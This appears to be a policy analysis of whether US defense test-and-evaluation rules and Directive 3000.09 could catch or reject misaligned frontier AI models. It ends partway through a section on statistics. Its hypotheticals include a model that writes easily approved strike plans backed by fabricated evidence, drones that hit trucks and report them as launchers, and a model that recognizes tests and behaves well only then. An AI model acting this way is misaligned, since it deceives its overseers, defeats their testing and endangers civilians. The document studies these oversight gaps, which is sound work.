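# Whether defense test-and-evaluation regimes can detect misaligned frontier models

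## Military testing, frontier models and the meaning of misalignment

The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since 2025, tests the weapons and software it buys, both before and after troops start to use them, and judges the results. It calls this work test and evaluation. For most purchases, the testers want to know whether the product works, such as whether a missile hits its target, a radio holds its signal in the rain, or an enemy can hack a network. DoD now also fields general-purpose AI models from commercial laboratories. A model might work very well and still be what researchers call misaligned, meaning that it has goals or dispositions that conflict with what its developers or legitimate users intend. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not a test ever creates those conditions.

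Whether DoD's tests could detect misalignment and whether anyone at DoD could reject a model because of it are separate questions, and the answers may well differ. Both depend on how the military tests systems and who approves what.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system. Under the Department of Defense's *DOD Instruction 5000.89* (2020), program managers use it to find faults early, when repairs are cheap, and to verify that the system complies with its contract and technical requirements. The work begins earlier, when officials are writing the requirements, because testers can only check a requirement that is "measurable, testable, and achievable". If the contract calls for a radio with a range of 30 kilometers, a developmental tester measures the range.

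Operational testing assesses whether a system is useful in war. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *DOD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which replaced the operational half of the older instruction. Typical military users run the version of the system that troops will get, in realistic combat conditions and against realistic threats. Evaluators then judge its effectiveness (how well a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions) and its suitability (whether the unit can keep it going in the field, given its reliability, upkeep, safety and training demands). Where it makes sense, they also judge how well the system survives attack and how well it destroys a target. The maker's employees may take part only as far as they would support the system in a real deployment. A radio that reaches its required 30 kilometers can still fail operational testing if a soldier wearing gloves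 can't change the channel.

Operational testers assess early prototypes, run a full initial test before a major system enters full-rate production or a software system is fully deployed, and test again after fielding if the system, its mission or the threat has changed. For AI systems that keep evolving, DoD wants this later testing to be "more dynamic".

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its real use. Together with testing and evaluation, they make up the abbreviation TEVV. DoD's 2024 instruction, however, defines both words for computer simulations only. A simulated missile is verified if it matches the designer's description and valid if it matches the real missile closely enough for the purpose, and "model" in those definitions does not mean an AI model. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security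 and Emerging Technology gave the broader sense in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), saying that good TEVV helps the military manage risk, makes sure that systems operate as intended, and lets operators understand their strengths and limits. "As intended" is easy to define for a radio because the contract states what the radio should do.

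### Who does what

The program manager runs the purchase, pays for the tests, assembles the test team, and makes sure the team has a say in the requirements and the contract. Each military department also has an operational test agency, which plans and runs the operational tests and writes the reports. The agency answers to the head of the service rather than the program manager, so the evaluators' careers don't depend on selling the system.

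Above them sits the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an adviser to the Secretary of Defense. Amy Henninger was sworn in as director in March 2026, according to DOT&E. The director keeps a list of programs under oversight, and operational tests of those programs cannot start until the director approves the plan. After testing, the director sends an independent report to the Secretary's office, the official in charge of the purchase, and Congress. Under federal law, a major weapon cannot go beyond low-rate production without that report, which gives the director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the oversight list shrank from 265 programs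 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) has a smaller role in testing. The CDAO has principal responsibility for AI across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, and until August 2025 reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. DoD then moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing. The CDAO issues guidance and best practices for testing AI systems and helps develop common tools, but these functions do not give it the power to pass or fail a particular system.

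The milestone decision authority, the official who approves each stage of a program, decides whether the program proceeds. Testers only inform that decision, though they can make it awkward, and DOT&E can hold up a test.

### Models that nobody built to order

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A commercial laboratory designs and trains it for all kinds of customers, usually before DoD has signed a contract, and the same model may write advertising copy and summarize intelligence. It has no specification of the kind a radio has. DoD can write requirements for a particular job, but the laboratory did not design the model to meet them, and they cover only a small part of what it can do.

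Testers cannot read an AI model's logic from its code. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI, explains that programmers write a conventional system's decision rules by hand, while an AI system derives its logic from patterns in training data. The department's developmental testing office acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging.

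*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System and helped generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry also point out that older military AI does one task and stays fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so a single test before fielding suits them poorly.

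Several of the ordinary rules fit badly too:

- DoD excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by reward) from its manual on testing AI, and promised to update it when the procedures mature. Frontier models are generative, and laboratories commonly train them with reinforcement learning as well.
- If a program buys access to a model as a service, and the service matters to combat, operational testing still applies. The test strategy, though, will "primarily focus" on whether the service survives cyberattack and works with other systems.
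- A program joins DOT&E's oversight list because of its cost, because Congress or DoD takes a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical warfighting capability. A model license may be cheap by the standards of a warship, so its place on the list could come down to a judgment call.
- Under DoD's AI strategy of January 2026, the department must adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. For programs on the oversight list, a test plan has to reach DOT&E 30 days before the test begins, unless everyone agrees to a shorter timetable. The lead time for the paperwork alone would use up the whole window.

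That strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The board could presumably waive much of what DoD's instructions and manuals require.

### Four ways to get a bad strike plan

Suppose a staff officer asks a model to draft a plan for a strike on an enemy air-defense battery outside a town. The model's plan puts the aim point on a warehouse 400 meters from the battery. This error could have four different causes.

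If this was a **malfunction**, the model mixed up two grid references in the intelligence reports or made one up. It was doing the job the officer gave it, but badly, and may get the answer right on a second try.

In **operator misuse**, the officer is at fault. He might want the warehouse hit for his own reasons and give the model a false description to make the plan look legitimate. Less maliciously, he might pick aim points with a model that DoD had approved for summarizing reports.

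**Enemy tampering.** The enemy planted fake sightings in the reports the model reads, or much earlier put doctored examples into its training data, an attack that DoD's manual calls data poisoning.

**Misalignment.** The model had interpreted every report correctly and would have given the battery's correct position if asked directly. But in training it was rewarded when human reviewers approved its drafts, so it learned to write plans that reviewers approve, which is nearly the same as writing good plans. The battery stood beside a school, so a plan to strike it would have led to legal review, questions and delay. A plan to strike an empty warehouse, with the evidence written up to match, would have been approved quickly.

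The officer who receives the plan cannot tell from the plan alone whether the model malfunctioned or is misaligned. Comparing errors across many plans would help, but it requires someone who knows the right answers. Malfunctions should produce errors that are scattered or clustered around hard inputs, while a misaligned model's errors consistently favor whatever gets approved.

The categories also overlap. A model trained on poisoned data may plan flawlessly until a certain phrase appears in a report, then target the wrong building every time. Its users would reject this disposition, so the model is misaligned by the definition above, and "tampering" describes only the cause. The definition is also awkward because developers and legitimate users can intend different things. Anthropic and DoD fell out in 2026 over the company's attempts to enforce limits on how the military used Claude. A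 model that declines a lawful order because its developer trained it to do so is behaving as the developer intends but not as the military does.

For the systems it covers, DoD's AI test manual has testers address the first three causes. They measure accuracy and plan for hallucinations, consider misuse as part of system safety, and attack the system with poisoned data and deceptive inputs. The manual comes closest to the fourth cause with "emergent behavior", which DoD defines as unexpected patterns that nobody explicitly programmed and that arise from interactions inside a complex AI system. Testers have to document such behavior when they see it, but they might never see any from the warehouse model.

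### The argument in four premises

The case for doubting that military testing can deal with misalignment goes like this:

1. DoD's testing regimes check performance against requirements, under stated conditions.
2. A capable misaligned model could meet those requirements in every test.
3. A pass is therefore weak evidence about the model's goals.
4. To refuse a model over its goals, DoD needs a criterion, evidence that the model fails it, and an official with the authority to say no.

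Premises 1 to 3 are about detection, while premise 4 is about refusal and is independent of the others. DoD might learn how to find hidden goals but have no rule for rejecting models that have them, or it might have an excellent rule but no way of telling which models break it.

Developmental testing checks a system against its requirements. Operational testing is broader, because evaluators consider whole missions as well as contract terms, and testers must record unexpected outcomes. They would not overlook a model's bizarre behavior during an operational test just because no requirement forbade it. But they still evaluate only how the model behaves in the scenarios they chose, and they are not required to establish why it behaved well.

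The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is only a claim about what could happen. People tend to imagine that it might come true because the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. But the warehouse model's behavior can differ between testing and the field without it. In a test, the people scoring the plans know where the battery is, so the model writes the correct plan to win approval. In the field, reviewers under time pressure often don't know, so the model writes the plan that looks right to them. The same disposition therefore produces different behavior. More realism, the standard military remedy for misleading tests, helps only in part, because a trial that somebody can score always differs in that respect from a mission that nobody can score.

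A long series of trials would probably expose a crude misaligned goal. A model that cannot tell a test from real use, and whose goal does not happen to coincide with good scores, could pass every time only by luck. How often real misaligned models would pass is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on whether testers can examine a model's training data and internal workings as well as its answers. DoD's manual tells testers to seek contract terms that give them the training data and the trained parameters. That is a natural request to make of a contractor who builds a model for one program, but a laboratory selling the same model worldwide may be less willing to agree.

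If premise 2 holds, premise 3 follows mostly by arithmetic. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and 95 percent of the sound models and 90 percent of the misaligned ones pass the tests. Then 855 sound models and 90 misaligned ones pass, so the misaligned share falls only from 10 percent before the tests to 9.5 percent among the models that passed. Had the tests caught half of the misaligned models, the share would have dropped to about 5.5 percent, a useful reduction. A pass is therefore evidence of alignment only to the extent that sound models pass more often than misaligned ones, and a high pass mark does nothing by itself to separate them. A pass can still be strong evidence that the model drafts good plans when someone is checking.

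DoD can write a criterion for how a model tends to behave. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that new contract guidance requires language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about outputs that seem to break those principles. This procedure depends on somebody noticing such an output, so it may never catch a model whose disposition doesn't show in noticeable ways. It is less clear who has authority over assurance. Kane and Chaudhry observe that the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but named no office responsible for it.

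Much also depends on who carries the burden of proof. If DoD must show that a model has bad goals before refusing it, everything in premises 1 to 3 favors the model. But if the laboratory must show that its model is trustworthy, an official could refuse it for lack of evidence, without having to catch it misbehaving.

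## What Directive 3000.09 reviews and what it counts as a failure

Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense (DoD) policy on weapons that choose their own targets, and its latest public text is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Three senior officials must verify that such a weapon meets a list of conditions before a program can develop it, and again before troops can use it. DoD has already put the burden of proof for these weapons on whoever wants them, so the officials can reject one without evidence that it has misbehaved. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter issued the original directive in November 2012, when he was Deputy Secretary of Defense, and DoD last updated it in January 2023.

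The directive allows DoD to build an autonomous weapon if it is lawful and the right people approve it, though it is often mistaken for a ban. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside DoD believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Xiaodon Liang points out in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

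### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

DoD calls a weapon system autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of them, for engagement. Autonomous weapons include those DoD calls "operator-supervised", which an operator watches and can stop.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. On its own, it may search for and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones already selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact. The operator can select a specific group, such as a particular flotilla, but not a general type of target. A drone sent to destroy three tanks that an operator picked out on a screen is semi-autonomous. The same drone is autonomous if the operator sends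 it to destroy any tank of a certain model it finds.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select its own targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that its makers *intend* to engage only targets an operator has selected. The difference hardly matters for an ordinary missile, because engineers either write target-selection software or leave it out. But a weapon running a general-purpose model may be able to choose targets even if its designers want it only to fly toward the ones an operator chose. The program office would presumably class that weapon as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from the senior review. The classification thus relies on the builders' intentions, and a misaligned model by definition departs from somebody's intentions. A strict official could point to the word "can" and call the weapon autonomous, but the exemption also depends on whether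 the weapon has any mode in which people intend it to act autonomously.

### Senior review, step by step

Officials review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B for major programs and after the preliminary design review for others. DoD defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments, so a prototype that a unit takes into combat counts as fielded regardless of its label in the contract.

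The approvers at each stage, and what they have to verify, are as follows:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officials | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
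| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | The system, its doctrine and its training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Limits on engagements | The design keeps them within a time, an area and other limits that match commanders' and operators' intentions; otherwise the weapon stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
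| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests assess the system under realistic conditions and show that DoD can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training, a readable interface and a clear way to switch functions off |
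| AI | Plans exist for following DoD's ethical principles for AI | Deployment and use will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

A working group advises the approvers, with members from several offices, including DoD's General Counsel, the CDAO and DOT&E. A weapon needs approval from all three approvers at each stage, so each effectively has a veto. If the review does not result in approval, DoD's flow chart for the process ends with the words "Do not develop or field the system."

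The directive gives officials clear authority to refuse a weapon, and one of its review conditions partly covers misalignment. Before development, they check that the weapon's engagements will match commanders' and operators' intentions, a condition that a weapon pursuing a goal of its own could easily break. But at that stage they are reviewing a design, and the design of a system built around a frontier model reveals little about what goals the model learned in training. The condition isn't on the list for the fielding review. DoD's general policy still requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that it holds, so the evidence at fielding is mostly test results, and a capable misaligned model might do very well on those tests. Neither list requires an alignment audit, which investigates a model for hidden or unwanted goals using its behavior, training data or internal workings, though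 nothing prevents an Under Secretary from demanding one.

The requirement for quick reprogramming is meant to let DoD correct unintended behavior that turns up after fielding. It makes sense for software that a contractor wrote line by line. If the weapon runs on a commercial laboratory's model, DoD may be able to change the model's instructions, but the laboratory may be the only organization that can retrain it. Either way, the correction can't begin until somebody notices the behavior.

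#### Exemptions and the waiver

Several kinds of weapon don't need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which DoD intends them to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people.
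- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on deployment, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on materiel. Some kinds of jamming would qualify.

The exemptions for defense are reasonable for their purpose, since operators don't have time to select thirty incoming missiles one by one. Exempt weapons still need the approvals required for any DoD purchase, and programs are supposed to document the reason for the exemption twice, before development and before fielding.

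The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The Vice Chairman or any Under Secretary who takes part in senior reviews may request the waiver, so the request can come from someone who would otherwise have had to approve the weapon. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers. Its testing rules still apply under a waiver, although the Barrier Removal Board might be able to lift some of them because they are DoD policy rather than statute.

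It is hard to know how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report according to which no weapon was known to have gone through it, and a DoD official declined to comment on the subject in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. The veto is difficult to evaluate because outsiders can't see whether officials have refused weapons or have never received a hard case.

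### What counts as a failure

Much of the directive is meant to minimize "the probability and consequences of failures". The Department of Defense defines a failure as an actual or perceived "degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The definition lists possible causes, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, enemy hacking, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

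In a hypothetical weapon, a model flies armed drones against mobile missile launchers. In training it earned a reward for each confirmed kill, and it came to pursue confirmed kills, which are almost the same thing as destroyed launchers. It has since learned that a truck burned under a camouflage net looks a lot like a launcher in the pictures analysts use to confirm kills. Because trucks are easier to find, it hits them and reports them as launchers.

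A misaligned weapon that acts on its goal almost certainly fits the directive's definition of failure, because the system as a whole does not perform as its commanders intended and the list of causes is explicitly open-ended. On a narrow reading, this isn't a failure. The model can tell a truck from a launcher, so there is no inability, and it never had the goal its designers wanted, so it has not lost any functionality. That reading is unconvincing because it ignores how the whole system performs.

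The list still matters because it covers malfunction, human error and enemy action, but not a model's own goals. Test planners working from it would send the drones into jamming and decoys, but would probably not think to check whether the model prefers targets that are easy to confirm.

Whether a disposition counts as a failure before the model has acted on it is less clear, but an analogy with hardware suggests it could. A missile with a cracked seal is unable to perform as designed even in its crate, and an inspector may reject it without waiting for a launch to go wrong. If someone could show that a model was disposed to hit trucks whenever nobody on the ground would check, that disposition would be a similar defect. However, inspectors know how cracks lead to failed launches, and their specification sets a limit on crack size. Reviewers would need something comparable for dispositions,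 and the directive does not supply it. The word "perceived" does not help much, since it applies only after people have perceived something.

DoD also defines *minimizing* failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still meets its mission objectives. The department doesn't want programs to reach perfect safety by building weapons that never fire. As a result, the standard depends mostly on the term "unintended engagement", which is narrower than "failure".

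DoD defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It includes excessive collateral damage, meaning damage to people and things around the target beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This definition suits the truck-hunting drones because it does not depend on the cause. A tester who finds burned trucks where the commander wanted burned launchers can record an unintended engagement without knowing what the model was trying to do. When an offensive weapon strikes the wrong thing by itself, the rule counts it against the weapon whether the cause was misalignment or malfunction.

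But a model can pursue its own goal without causing an unintended engagement, for example by holding its fire. Suppose the drone model learned to avoid losing drones, and so keeps failing to find launchers with good air defenses. It has used no force against anything it shouldn't have. Testers would record a low hit rate against defended launchers, which they would also expect from a sound model.

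The model might also cause a wrong strike by misleading the operator. In the earlier example, a staff officer's model recommended a warehouse in place of the air-defense battery. He read the plan, believed the evidence and approved the aim point. On a literal reading of the definition, the strike was against an object that he intended to hit. The common-sense view is that he intended to hit the battery and only believed that it stood where the warehouse was, but the definition doesn't settle which intention counts.

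Under a literal reading of the directive, a model that is good enough at persuading its operators could choose targets for months without causing an unintended engagement.

### When the laboratory updates the model

DoD has to adopt new commercial models within 30 days, so a weapon that passed its tests with one version may soon run on another. As worded, the directive's retesting rule covers this. After initial operational testing, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate verification, validation, testing and evaluation, as DOT&E directs, and replacing the model is plainly a change.

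The retest is meant to ensure that the change has not degraded "critical safety features". Testers would check that the abort command still works and that the drones still turn back at the edge of their area. They must also identify new operating states, and DOT&E may order extra tests of each one. DoD defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. This definition suits a weapon with a few modes, such as searching, tracking, attacking and returning. But a new version of the model could keep the same modes and have quite different preferences about what to attack, and testers would then find no new state to examine.

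An update sends the weapon back to senior review if the system's algorithms "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, to the point where the weapon falls outside the scope of their approval. The directive has no measure of what is substantial. Two versions of a model can share a name and an architecture and still behave differently, and a program manager who has to adopt a new model within a month has a strong incentive to call the difference minor. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs a new review, but only at the request of the service or agency concerned.

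DoD also has to know when the model has changed. A laboratory that runs a model on its own servers can alter it without shipping anything. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, addresses this by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If contracts enforce that, undisclosed updates should be rare. The fielding review's monitoring requirement covers a related problem, which is that an unchanged model may behave differently when its inputs or mission change.

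### One model in three jobs

Suppose a command uses the same laboratory's model to rank targets, to direct armed drones and to help with office work.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, Claude did something like ranking targets inside Maven during the Iran campaign. If people approved every target, the model did not select any in DoD's sense. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to cue possible targets to an operator and prioritize selected ones, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select. So even if Maven counts as part of a weapon system, it is exempt from senior review, but the directive's testing rules still apply and require an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". If Maven is only software that advises people, the directive doesn't apply, because it covers only weapon systems.

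The department's public position leads to the same result. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a Pentagon official states that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The Iran campaign's first day had roughly 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. The time each approver had depends on how many approvers there were, but the directive sets no minimum review time, and an operator who approves whatever comes up next on the screen still formally controls the decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that DoD should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. That would bring the software under the directive, but it would still count as semi-autonomous if a person gave final approval, unless the definitions changed too.

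Practice may change before the definitions do. According to the same Bloomberg report, DoD revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without public disclosure and now envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the action is a strike and the human only monitors, the system is a supervised autonomous weapon, which needs senior review if it is offensive.

If a model directing armed drones picks out targets and attacks them, the weapon is autonomous, and Directive 3000.09 requires senior review before development and again before fielding, even if an operator can call the drones off. Small changes in the job would take the weapon out of review, though the model could have the same unwanted goals. If a person chooses each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If supervised drones only shoot down incoming missiles over a base, the exemption for defense applies.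 The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't cover a model that breaks into the enemy's air-defense network instead of bombing it.

An assistant that summarizes reports and drafts emails isn't a weapon system, so the directive's review and testing rules don't apply to it. But only its users' habits keep it to office work, and the staff officer with the strike plan might have been using such an assistant.

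Only the offensive drones reach senior review, where officials approve or reject the weapon rather than the model inside it. Three officials could reject the drones because they distrusted the model, and other offices could keep using it to rank targets. The directive has no procedure for passing the officials' doubts on to offices that use the model for other purposes.

### The overdue update

The June memorandum ordered DoD to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". No new version was publicly known by early October, so the January 2023 text still appears to be in force. An unpublicized update is possible, though, because the targeting doctrine changed in April and the public learned of it only later.

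Respect for the chain of command is closer to a criterion about a model's dispositions than anything in the 2023 text, but it covers only part of them. The truck-hunting drones would probably pass a test of respect for authority because they obey every order to launch, return and stand down.

People outside DoD have asked for different things from the update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense a week after the memorandum, worried that a rushed revision would compress testing and reduce safeguards against friendly fire and civilian harm. His first question covered "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" alongside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which suggests that he sees the same gap as CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tighter definitions within the existing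 framework, on the grounds that people routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Tighter definitions would help officials sort weapons consistently, but would help less with a model whose behavior doesn't match the category its makers intended.

### What the Senate bill would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, finished on June 10, would write the directive's review process into law, the Arms Control Association reports. It would also codify the phrase about appropriate human judgment and explain more of what it means. Weapons would have to allow supervision by human operators, intervention or termination, and manual control through a fail-safe. They would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The draft bars the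 use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not bar AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

DOT&E would have to ensure that these weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions and are robust enough to minimize failures, though the Pentagon has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. This requirement is worded almost identically to the directive's and has the same limits when a model behaves well in every test.

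Two of the additions, the incident repository and the records of target selection, could do more to expose a misaligned model. The committee wants the repository to cover system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Investigators can learn little from one odd strike about whether a model malfunctioned or pursued something else, but a few hundred entries in which the model favored easily confirmed targets would be hard to explain as chance. The repository would still contain only what people noticed and reported. The records of target selection are useful for the same purpose, but a language model's written reasons may not be the reasons it acted on, and the model that recommended the warehouse would have recorded persuasive ones.

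If Congress wrote the testing requirements into law, they would also be harder to set aside, because neither the Barrier Removal Board nor an updated directive could override them. But a law that copied the existing process might well include the Deputy Secretary's waiver.

The bill is not law. The committee's text largely follows one that Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8. The Republican majority accepted it into the base draft, which improves its chances, but the House and Senate still have to agree on a final version. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, published after Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's September 30 memorandum on autonomous warfare, notes that a related provision, Section 917, was only in the Senate version. Section 917 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems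 with its own budget line and authority to run operational tests. The organization that most wanted to field autonomous weapons would then also test them, which DoD has otherwise tried to avoid by keeping its operational testers independent of program managers.

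## Reliability and what a clean test record proves

Officials who approve autonomous weapons for fielding rely mostly on test results, which are usually counts of trials and failures. How much a clean record proves depends on the number of trials and on whether the system behaves the same way in trials as in use. Military testers have long experience in choosing the number of trials. But a misaligned model may behave differently in use, in which case even a very long clean record proves little.

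### How testers design a trial

Testers work from two Department of Defense documents from December 2024, a general instruction on operational testing and a manual on testing AI. The manual excludes generative AI, so testers of a frontier model would have to borrow methods from it.

Test planning starts at the beginning of the program. The test team identifies the functions the mission depends on and how enemy action could affect them, then uses those risks to decide how much testing it needs. It bases its scenarios on the military's plans for using the system and is supposed to include extreme environments, jamming and cyberattack.

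Nobody can test every combination of conditions. Suppose a team is testing drones that hunt mobile missile launchers, and the conditions that matter are day or night, desert or forest, jamming or none, launchers with or without camouflage, and civilian vehicles nearby or not. Those five factors give 32 combinations. Statisticians use methods called design of experiments to choose a subset that still separates the effects. With a well-chosen 16 of the 32, the team can estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, as long as nothing important happens only when three or more coincide. That assumption is reasonable for a radar, but less so for a model whose bad behavior appears only at night, under jamming, with no civilian vehicles nearby.

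Much of the instruction guards against testers fooling themselves or giving in to pressure. The team writes down the test's limitations in advance. Once testing starts, it can't change the plan, such as by dropping a trial with inconvenient results, without consulting the head of the test agency. If required data are lost, the test is incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. The test agency and DOT&E's staff analyze the data separately.

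For AI, the Department of Defense adds rules about data. Developers train the model on one dataset, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers hold a fourth, the independent test dataset. It must have no examples in common with the other three, include cases unlike anything in the training data, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. The program manager appoints a "trusted agent" to help the testers maintain the datasets and keep the reserved ones from the developers.

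Keeping test data secret is sound practice for a model that a contractor trains to recognize vehicles. With a frontier model, testers can keep their own questions secret, but they can't easily show that nothing similar was in a training set that includes much of the internet. Even if secrecy stops the model from learning the answers in advance, the model may still detect that it is being tested.

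The manual requires testers to define what makes a test adequate, and one measure it suggests is how closely the test data represent the real operating environment. This measure compares features such as terrain, weather and types of vehicle. Two sets of images could match on all of these and still differ in some detail that a model could use to identify which set came from a test range.

### How they score it

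A vehicle-spotting model gets three standard scores. Accuracy is the share of all its classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of its positive calls that are correct, and recall is the share of the real targets that it finds. If there are 120 launchers on the range and the model labels 100 objects as launchers, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 90 percent and its recall is 75 percent. A model can have excellent precision and poor recall if it labels an object as a launcher only when its confidence score is very high.

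Operational testers then look at the whole system, including the people. They measure how often it does its assigned tasks correctly, how long it takes, and how often it performs "unintended tasks". They also assess whether users can predict what it will do and recognize and react to unexpected behavior in time. The count of unintended tasks is the most useful of these for finding misalignment because, like a count of unintended engagements, it includes every case regardless of cause.

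All of these scores need somebody who knows the right answer. On a range, that is easy, because the testers parked the launchers themselves.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that Air Force testing of AI was largely ad hoc. In the chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a DOT&E official told the committee that his office's "tried-and-true" test designs were insufficient for fully testing AI-enabled systems, and that it had no equivalent designs for AI yet. He also asked, "How much testing is enough?" DOT&E published the AI manual the following year, but the manual doesn't set a number of trials.

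### How many clean trials are enough

The standard calculation assumes a fixed system with a chance *p* of failing on any one use. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance of failure as a real use, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose DoD wants to show that the drones fail less than once in 1,000 missions. By convention, the testers need to run enough trials that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The chance of passing *n* trials is 0.999ⁿ, which first drops to 0.05 or less at 2,995 trials. After 2,995 trials without a failure, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

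A clean record of *n* trials rules out, with 95 percent confidence, failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. Thirty clean trials rule out rates above about 10 percent, and 300 rule out rates above about 1 percent. Ruling out rates above about 0.1 percent takes 2,995 clean trials, or about 4,740 trials if one of them fails.

At ten missions a day, 2,995 live trials take ten months, so testers lean on simulation and on statistical methods that carry evidence forward from earlier tests. Testing the model alone is much faster. The National Academies' committee heard that a developer on Project Maven, the military's program for finding targets with AI, had cut model evaluation time from months to hours. But tools of this kind still checked the accuracy of models in isolation. A team can run thousands of cheap trials that look little like war or a few dozen expensive, more realistic ones, but the formula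 counts every trial as equal to a real mission.

### When the model recognizes the test

Suppose the misaligned drones from the discussion of Directive 3000.09, whose model learned to strike trucks and report them as launchers, do this in 10 percent of real missions. Suppose also that the model recognizes a test 99 percent of the time, perhaps from the coordinates of a known range or the absence of radio traffic from other units, and hunts launchers honestly whenever it does. These figures are invented, though researchers do run experiments to measure how often real models recognize tests.

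The model misbehaves in a trial only when it fails to recognize the test, which happens 1 percent of the time, and then in only one case out of ten. Its failure rate under test is therefore 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1 percent, compared with a real rate of 10 percent. The chance that it gets through 300 trials without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent.

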